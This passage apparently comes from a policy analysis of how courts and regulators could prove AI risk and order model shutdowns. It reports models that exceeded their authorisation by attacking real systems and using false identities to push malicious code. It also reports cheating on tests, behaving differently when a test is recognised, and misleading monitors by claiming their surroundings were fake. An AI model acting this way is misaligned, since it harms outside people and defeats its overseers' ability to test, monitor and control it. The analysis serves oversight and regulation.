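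Legislators could divide the burden of proof. A developer would have to produce specified evidence, such as the results of shutdown tests, and the government would have to show that this evidence revealed too great a risk. If the developer withheld the evidence or never ran the tests, the government could presume that the missing results would have shown too great a risk. This would keep developers from benefiting by withholding evidence or skipping tests, but would not require them to prove that nothing could ever go wrong.

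### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft has no legal force. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

The draft puts the burden on the government. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how it would work:

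1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically assesses a developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator, provided the fee does not depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of the kinds the draft covers, it must tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department can then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

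The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, must involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The 72-hour reporting period begins when the assessment ends, so an evaluator who found something alarming in the first week of a long review might have no duty to report it for months.

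Anthropic's earlier proposals were broader. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) suggested that an agency could act when an evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite a model's safeguards. That wording does not require the risk to be imminent. The framework also offered ways to limit the agency, such as requiring it to go to court or preventing it from acting on its own assessment of risk. Under that last option, the agency could not act if it disagreed with a reassuring evaluation.

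A government that has to prove danger needs good evidence, and under the draft much of that evidence would come from an evaluator the developer chose. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft sets no standards or licensing for evaluators, who can certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

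In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the government would face an "absurdly high bar". He explained that the department would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would not defer to the department's view. The draft would also tell the judge to consider the harm that a restriction might do to the developer and others (C1 in the decision rule), with no matching instruction about the harm of leaving the model alone (C2). This one-sided instruction could affect a close decision, even though a judge would be unlikely to forget the catastrophe, since it is the reason for the case.

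The history of asbestos regulation supports Calvin's worry about alternatives. In 1989, after ten years of work, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products under a law that required it to choose the least burdensome way to control the risk. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not properly considered milder measures. Congress removed the requirement in 2016. If regulators could not meet that test for a substance known to cause cancer, they would struggle to meet it in an emergency involving a new AI model.

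Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that stopping a model is a substantial power that needs safeguards against abuse. He compared the draft to how courts handle urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but agreed that the standard must not be so strict that the government never uses the power. Cimino said the draft would require a report whenever a model broke containment and reached outside systems, and that a court could halt a developer's internal use of a model. By his account, the Hugging Face break-in would at least have led to a report.

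Mowshowitz argues for the reverse order, in which the government stops a dangerous model first and argues about it afterwards. Bullock is less critical. He prefers the FRONTIER Act but thinks weakening the shutdown power could make sense if one did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Anthropic has reasons to distrust the Trump administration. CNA reported that the administration barred the company from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

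Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable response to that danger, and judges can act within hours in an emergency. The requirement to rule out every alternative is harder to defend. The June framework contained a better compromise, a temporary restriction that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would allow quick action while making it hard for an official to keep a company shut down out of spite.

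Anthropic has promised to rewrite the parts of the draft that override state law. It should also clarify how the draft affects other federal powers. CNA reported that the text would prohibit any other federal agency or officer from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls or national security powers. The difference matters because the June restrictions were export controls.

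### "Reasonably believes", "determines" and "imminent"

Small differences in wording can change how much an official has to prove. British statutes often let officials act when they *reasonably believe* something. The official must hold the belief and have grounds that would persuade a reasonable person, but the belief can turn out to be wrong. In 1941 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a wartime Home Secretary's word that he had reasonable cause to detain a man, without requiring him to show his grounds. Later judges rejected that approach. Reasonable belief is a fairly low standard, and it suits decisions that officials make quickly and can reverse.

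Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary must instead determine that a covered incident has occurred. Because the incident is a past event, the Secretary does not need to estimate the chance of a future disaster. But the word "determines" does not specify how sure the Secretary must be. A court would have to work that out from the rest of the Act and general administrative law.

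The effect of the word *imminent* depends on whether the risk or the disaster itself must be imminent. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. A model that creates such a risk today seems to qualify even if the disaster might be a year away. The Supreme Court read similar words in a waste-disposal law this way in 1996, when it said that a threat must exist now, although people may not feel its effects until later.

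The test is much harder to meet if the disaster itself must be about to happen. It would work poorly for a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to escape, because officials might see nothing imminent until they could no longer stop it. Under the more useful definition in US workplace safety law, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement process could remove it. By that definition, an AI risk would be imminent if waiting for the normal procedure might mean acting too late.

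The FRONTIER Act sets a lower threshold for requiring a company to report an incident than for allowing an official to intervene. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four reporting triggers, including any loss of control of a model, require no harm, while the emergency power applies only to very large risks. This is sensible because an unnecessary report does far less damage than an unnecessary shutdown. The lower reporting threshold also gives officials a chance to gather evidence before they need it.

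### How American courts treat uncertain risk

American courts have decided many cases about dangers that scientists could not measure precisely. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged limits on lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to act if emissions "will endanger" public health. The companies wanted the agency to prove actual harm, which was difficult because people also absorbed lead from food and paint. A federal appeals court upheld the limits by five votes to four. It reasoned that danger depends on the probability and severity of a harm, so a small chance of a very serious harm can be enough. This reasoning is close to the decision rule, in which a larger possible loss lowers the threshold.

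The Supreme Court was more demanding four years later in the *Benzene* case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the agency's policy was to assume no level of a cancer-causing substance was safe. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that the agency first had to show the existing level posed a significant risk. He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly not significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-1,000 chance significant.

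The opinion required the agency to show that a significant risk was more likely than not to exist, but not that any given worker was more likely than not to get cancer. Similarly, a statute could require an official to be more than 50% sure that a model has at least a 2% chance of escaping control. A court that mistakenly required a more than 50% chance of escape would block almost every restriction. Stevens added that the agency did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable science supported them. The agency collected more evidence and adopted the same limit of one part per million in 1987.

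An AI regulator that assumed every model above a certain computing threshold was dangerous would be making much the same mistake as the benzene regulators, unless Congress had written that presumption into the law. But lead and benzene were easier cases, because researchers could measure doses and compare exposed people with others, whereas there are no past AI takeovers to study. The cases show that officials may act on incomplete evidence about a particular danger, but not that a court would accept a forecast based mainly on argument.

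In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. For the previous 40 years, federal courts had usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges still give agencies some latitude on facts. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. But a judge could largely defer to the Secretary on whether a model might escape and still reject the Secretary's reading of "material" or "impending".

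If Congress simply prohibited an "unacceptable risk to human control", judges would ultimately decide what the phrase meant, possibly years after the first order. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can avoid this by expressly authorizing an agency to define a term. The AI Kill Switch Act does so for the companies and technology it covers, but not for a "covered incident", so a court would decide what counts as a "high-stakes context".

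Letting an agency define "unacceptable" would give the hardest value judgement to officials who answer to the President. In the *Benzene* case, Justice William Rehnquist voted against the benzene limit because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the agency to decide how much safety was worth its cost. No other justice joined his opinion, and the Court has very rarely struck down a law for that reason. Congress could still largely avoid the objection by deciding what level of risk is unacceptable and leaving the agency to work out how to measure the risk.

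## What tests and incidents can prove

Suppose a law lets an official restrict any model with more than a 2% chance of escaping its operators' control. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so the official would have to estimate it from tests of the model's capabilities and tendencies, past incidents, logs of its everyday work, and the arguments of its developer and other experts. In 2026, researchers learned a lot about how each kind of evidence can mislead.

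### Tests of capability

A capability test gives a model a task and records whether it succeeds. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built as its hardest hacking test. The models started without login details and had to take administrator control of the company's research computers. AISI had not planted a weakness for them to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

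Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence of an ability. If the model's true success rate were below 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But the result applies only to the conditions of the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that no security staff were defending the network, its software lacked recent updates, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result also doesn't show that either model would attack anyone unprompted, because AISI had told them to attack.

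Failing a test is weaker evidence about what a model can do than passing one, since a model may fail because the testers gave it too little time or poor tools. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability. AISI therefore treats the Zero Energy results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

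Human testers can also stop too early. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers could not use them. It then combined the flaws with another technique to produce an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A report written after the first stage would have understated the risk.

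A model may also refuse a task it could do. In some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes so that they would not hide the model's abilities. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that this is a choice about which error to prefer, although OpenAI's report on the model does not distinguish it from a technical decision. The choice is cautious, since a developer that counted refusals as failures could report a much lower score for an identical model.

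METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring can matter. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. METR (2026) calculated three results:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
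|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. If a law set its threshold at 40 hours, the model would be below it by the first method and above it by the other two. A legislator who wants to use a test score therefore has to specify how to score cheating.

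The cheating is itself also evidence, because a model that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules. AISI reported in July that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its hacking tests, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of them, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

### Tests of what a model tends to do

A *propensity test* puts a model in situations where it could misbehave and records how often it does. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes one that AISI ran before the model's release. AISI generally ran each of 100 scenarios five times. In each scenario, the model faced a difficult hacking exercise on which earlier attempts had failed, and it appeared to have internet access by accident. Other AI models simulated everything it could reach, so no real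 system was at risk. AISI turned off OpenAI's *classifiers*, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

GPT-6 Astra attacked open-source software outside the exercise in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. The true rates in this test may be higher, because some runs ended before the model had finished.

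Souly and colleagues then took the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks in early testing and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unauthorised actions fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. An operator could therefore have prevented most, but not all, of this behaviour with clearer instructions. In the original version of those ten scenarios, the model asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it took that as approval.

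AISI designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the 29.2% figure is not the chance that Astra will attack somebody in ordinary use. It is more useful for comparing models that faced the same conditions.

OpenAI was more favourable in its own report on Astra, where it says the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. It based this partly on a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings could be right, since a model might behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming and worse when stuck on a hacking problem. An official choosing between them should give more weight to the test that more closely resembles the work the model will do.

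### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run in 2025. They also found evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test. A model might therefore get a good result only because it recognised the test.

Car regulators have dealt with a similar problem. In 2015, US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Unlike those cars, an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. European regulators responded by also testing cars on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models while they do real work.

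Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated test environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

More recent results suggest that evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. In September, Anthropic reported on a simulated hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, which it had built after its models attacked real systems during tests. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model appeared to believe that at least part of the situation was fake. The model was right, so the test cannot show what it would have done if it had thought the situation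 was real. Souly and colleagues likewise suspect that awareness of the simulation caused some of Astra's attacks.

A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. But a developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a bad result by pointing out that the model knew it was in a simulation. A model that behaves well only when it believes its surroundings are real is safe only if it can reliably tell real systems from simulated ones. In the real incident behind Anthropic's exercise, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

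Evaluation awareness also makes improved test results hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. A company that retrains a misbehaving model and then reports clean test results may have fixed the problem or only hidden it, and more tests of the same kind may not show which.

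### What one test result is worth

Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new models, 50 would escape control if their developers released them. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones would flag 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. A flagged model would therefore have about a 30% chance of being dangerous (40 out of 135).

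Now suppose evaluation awareness halves the test's ability to detect dangerous models, while false alarms stay the same. The test then flags 20 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, and the chance that a flagged model is dangerous falls to about 17%.

| | Test catches 80% of dangerous models | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 30% | 17% |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 1.2% | 3.4% |

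Passing the weaker test is also less reassuring. A pass on the better test lowers the estimated risk from 5% to 1.2%, below the hypothetical legal limit of 2%. A pass on the weaker test lowers it only to 3.4%, so the official could still restrict the model.

If the law instead required the official to show that a model was more likely than not to escape, neither test would be enough on its own. Two positive results from the better test would raise the chance to about 77%, but only if their errors were unrelated. If both results came from the same unrealistic simulation, a safe model that failed the first test would probably fail the second.

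The starting figure of 5% is an assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, a model that tested positive on the better test would still have less than a 1% chance of being dangerous. A test cannot settle a dispute between people who start with very different estimates of the risk, though it should shift both sides' estimates in the same direction.

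### What an incident shows

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval for it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the classifiers, and the agents had not broken out of their test environment.

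An incident like this proves that a behaviour is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is outside the test. Even within the test, the overall rate of 10 runs in 122 combines models with very different rates. The behaviour occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models had no such incidents, but they had only 44 runs between them.

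A small number of clean runs proves little. Suppose all 122 runs had used a single model and nothing had gone wrong. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 122 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^122. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 2.5%, so an official could be 95% confident only that the model fails in fewer than about one run in 40. A company that used the model for 10,000 similar tasks might still see up to 250 failures. For a model with nine clean runs, roughly the average for those five, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 28%.

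Dividing three by the number of test runs without a failure gives an approximate upper limit on a model's failure rate, with 95% confidence. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs would therefore take about 30,000 runs without a failure. At $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $5 million. Showing a rate below one in a million would cost about $500 million. A regulator could reasonably ask a large developer to prove the first rate but not the second.

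This calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. AISI's runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used. If runs influence each other, 122 of them provide less information than 122 independent runs would.

### Counting incidents

Public incident records are a poor basis for estimating how often models fail. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents that draws on news reports and uses AI to write its summaries. One entry, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), combines a complaint that the model cited too little earlier mathematical research with a warning about loss of human control. The monitor can alert officials to a story, but a count of its entries would mix trivial complaints with serious failures.

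Developers' own records are much better evidence, but they are difficult to search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had entered real systems. That search missed a group of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, using automated scans, and found no others as serious. In most of those runs the models had no comparable opportunity to misbehave, so the results do not show that they misbehave only about once in 120 million runs.

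The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. If an authority treated the company with the most reports as the most dangerous, it would give every company a reason to search less.

### Disposition or human mistake

Several of the tests that went wrong in 2026 had setup mistakes, and people disagree about how much those mistakes explain. The software developer Simon Willison found the behaviour in AISI's test "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing classifiers. OpenAI noted that the agents knew which networks they were allowed to attack, but had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet. AISI admits that errors in some prompts made agents believe there was no solution within the rules. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

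Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed as it investigated. It had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had said they believed their targets were part of the simulation. Mondaq (2026) also attributes the models' internet access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, not to a deliberate escape. In September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It concluded that they had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task and had acted recklessly.

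Experiments gave better evidence than the models' explanations. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, attacked much less often when Anthropic gave it clues that its attack was unauthorised. Human error had given both models the opportunity to attack, but they responded differently to the same kind of correction.

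A regulator should ask for this kind of experiment after a serious incident, because the result affects what it should order. If clearer instructions stop the behaviour, the regulator could require better testing procedures. If the model continues regardless, the regulator has a reason to restrict the model itself. In either case, the human mistake should not be a complete excuse. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic's testing partner all made errors within a few months, so a model is not under reliable control if it is safe only when nobody makes a mistake.

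### Safeguards and monitoring logs

A test without safeguards shows what could happen if they failed or someone removed them, but not how risky the finished product is. Anthropic estimates that the classifiers on its public models would have blocked the first three of its incidents. A regulator deciding whether to allow a product therefore needs test results both with and without safeguards.

Developers can take this argument too far. They often run models without all the usual safeguards during research and testing, and the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened in those settings. Not selling models in that configuration reassures the public, but it does not help an organisation whose servers such a model has attacked.

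Logs of a model's work inside the company that built it can reveal behaviour that tests miss. The most worrying behaviour of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, emerged only during monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review had cleared the model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute argues that regulators and developers should rely less on pre-release testing and more on gradual release and continuous monitoring. The evidence from 2026 supports this, including Anthropic's acknowledgement that its pre-release checks did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

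The logs are too long for people to read in full, so companies use other AI models to search them. These monitors can make the same mistakes as the models they watch. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the log of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written that nothing around it was real, and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when the model's reasoning was removed.

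A model's written reasoning is still valuable, since it contained much of the evidence about why these incidents happened. But OpenAI says developers also need ways to check a model that don't depend on that reasoning. According to Martino Lena, the company reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, but said it would not accept a further decline. An official can ask for both the reasoning and logs of the model's actions, which are harder to misinterpret.

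### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a developer's argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. AISI has published a template for one of the simplest kinds, an argument that a system cannot carry out dangerous hacking. After Zero Energy, the developer of GPT-6.2 Astra could not plausibly make that argument and would instead have to show that its safeguards can contain the model.

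Suppose a developer claims that its isolated test environment fails once in 100 attempted escapes, and that a monitor misses one escape in 20. If these failures are unrelated, an escape goes unnoticed once in 2,000 attempts. But if whatever lets the model out also makes the monitor miss the escape, the rate could be close to one in 100. In the Mythos 5 incident, for example, the claim that the environment was fake accompanied the attack and also misled the monitor. A safety case is valuable because it states assumptions, such as that the failures are unrelated, so that somebody can test them.

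The weakness of a safety case is that the developer starts with the conclusion it wants to reach. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but it had missed a serious fire hazard. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An AI regulator could reduce this bias by paying a separate team to look for reasons why a safety case is wrong.

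### Expert judgement and other rare hazards

When data are lacking, officials have to rely on experts, but even specialists in testing AI models can underestimate them. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, Engadget reported, but two did. AISI also admitted after the July incident that it had been too slow to reconsider whether giving agents internet access was still an acceptable risk.

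Stix and colleagues decline to estimate how likely loss of control is, because they want to avoid broad speculation. They recommend concentrating on things people can observe and change, such as where a company uses a system, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do, since researchers still know too little about how a system's abilities and tendencies contribute to the risk. This is good advice for officials too, because it is much easier to check that an agent has no access to a payment system than to check that it would never misuse one.

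People often reply to these doubts that regulators of other rare hazards also act without direct evidence. Aviation rules require that each type of failure likely to destroy an airliner be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To prove this by flying, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure. Instead, engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. Nuclear regulators estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown in much the same way.

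Officials need not wait for a disaster, as the reply argues. But AI systems lack the long records of failure that aircraft parts have and, unlike a hydraulic pump, may behave differently when they recognise a test. Barrett and colleagues note that some researchers think standard methods of calculating risk cannot apply to loss of control for related reasons. STPA, the hazard analysis they apply to AI instead, does not produce a probability or determine whether a company should release a model.

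AI regulators can borrow the aviation approach for the parts of the problem that resemble engineering. They can measure how often a shutdown command works, how quickly staff notice an escape and how many systems an agent can reach. The chance that a model will try to resist control is much harder to measure, so regulators should not treat the total risk as certain just because the other figures are precise.

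### Who produces the evidence

The same test result can deserve different amounts of trust depending on who produced it and what they were allowed to see.

| Who tests | Example | Status | Access to the model and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI's hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra | Company policy | Complete |
| An outside evaluator | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Voluntary agreement | What the developer agrees to share |
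| An auditor that the developer may pay | Anthropic's draft bill | Company proposal | Set by the law, if Congress passed one |
| A government institute | AISI in Britain | Voluntary agreements | What the developer agrees to share |
| A government authority | The European Commission, under the EU AI Act | Law | It can demand documents and run its own evaluations |
| A government department | The US Department of Energy, under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Developers would have to take part before deploying a system |

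Developers know the most about their models but also have the most to gain from a favourable result. Their evidence is most convincing when it goes against their interests, as when OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's own Critical threshold for hacking. Anthropic similarly admitted that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chosen the one its employees found more usable, although that version scored slightly worse on alignment tests. It now thinks leaving certain alignment exercises out of that version's training was a mistake. An outsider who tested only the finished model could not have discovered the choice between versions.

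Outside evaluators may be more impartial, but they depend on the developer for access. METR's agreement with OpenAI gave OpenAI the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

Payment creates another conflict of interest, because even an auditor on a fixed fee might go easy on a developer to win its next contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Those auditors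 reported more accurately, and the factories then reduced their pollution. A law on AI audits could use the same arrangement, with developers paying into the fund.

Under voluntary agreements, government testers depend on developers for access, though not for income. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would make testing compulsory. It would also require the Department of Energy to estimate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios and other incidents. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that the department could spend much of its time estimating how often chatbots ignore instructions.

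Government testing also carries risks. In July, AISI's agents targeted real people because of how AISI, a public body, had set up its test. AISI said it intended to ask METR to review what had happened. An authority that can restrict models should not be the only judge of whether its own tests were sound.

Compulsory access would still leave developers with a lot of influence over the results. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but it often has to judge companies against criteria they wrote themselves under the Code of Practice. Martino Lena proposes that the Commission publish a list of the points at which developers make value judgements, such as how to count a refusal or when to stop testing. Each developer would have to explain its decision at each point. The Commission could then compare and challenge these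 decisions without first settling on a single correct method of testing.

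## Notice, the right to respond and emergency orders

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company reportedly had less than 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

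Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two provisions of existing export law, as no AI statute gave the department this power. One is the rule on an "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reported that Lutnick quoted those words in the letter but did not mention cybersecurity. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

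Neither provision fits the order well. The rule on military intelligence applies to users from particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered all foreigners. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, add that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. On 18 June, members of the House asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

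The government had a serious concern. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which could have let attackers use it to find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, a senior White House official anonymously told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Outsiders could not judge who was right because the government did not publish its criteria or its evidence.

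On 26 June the department let some US organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so another company could not tell from them what it would have to do in the same position.

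Mondaq reports that Anthropic chose to cooperate instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, a customer whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable 5, did sue, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the government's legal authority. Suits like this are difficult because Congress exempted most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or that Congress never authorised it.

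Informal requests are even harder to challenge. Also in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of organisations at the government's request. There was no order to appeal, but a company that had seen what happened to Anthropic might not have felt free to refuse.

The Atlantic Council article proposes three reforms. First, the Commerce Department should publish its criteria for restricting a model that is already in use, and Congress should then make them law. The criteria would cover which capabilities lead to a review, how serious a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Second, Congress should separate testing from enforcement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department's export bureau could restrict a model only based on a written finding from the center. Third, an emergency suspension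 would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which committees in both chambers of Congress would receive within 48 hours.

The second reform would have helped most in June, because it would have required someone with technical expertise to write down what was wrong with Fable 5. The third is too strict about when an official can act, because it would not allow an official to stop a model that was about to escape but had not yet harmed anyone. It also gives the company too little protection, since telling Congress about an order does not give the company a chance to answer it.

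### What a fair procedure requires

A fair procedure starts with *notice*. The authority tells the company what it thinks is wrong and what it may order, because a company can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about.

The company also needs *access to the evidence*, because the records of a test may show that the testers set it up wrongly, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test. It then needs *time to answer*, which for a technical finding means time to repeat the test.

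A *reasoned decision* explains why the authority accepted or rejected the answer. Writing one makes it harder for an official to ignore an inconvenient point, and it gives a court reasoning to examine. Finally, *independent review* lets someone who did not make the decision overturn it, which is useful because an official who has publicly shut down a popular product may be slow to admit an error.

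All of this takes time, and an authority may not have much.

### Weighing fairness against urgency

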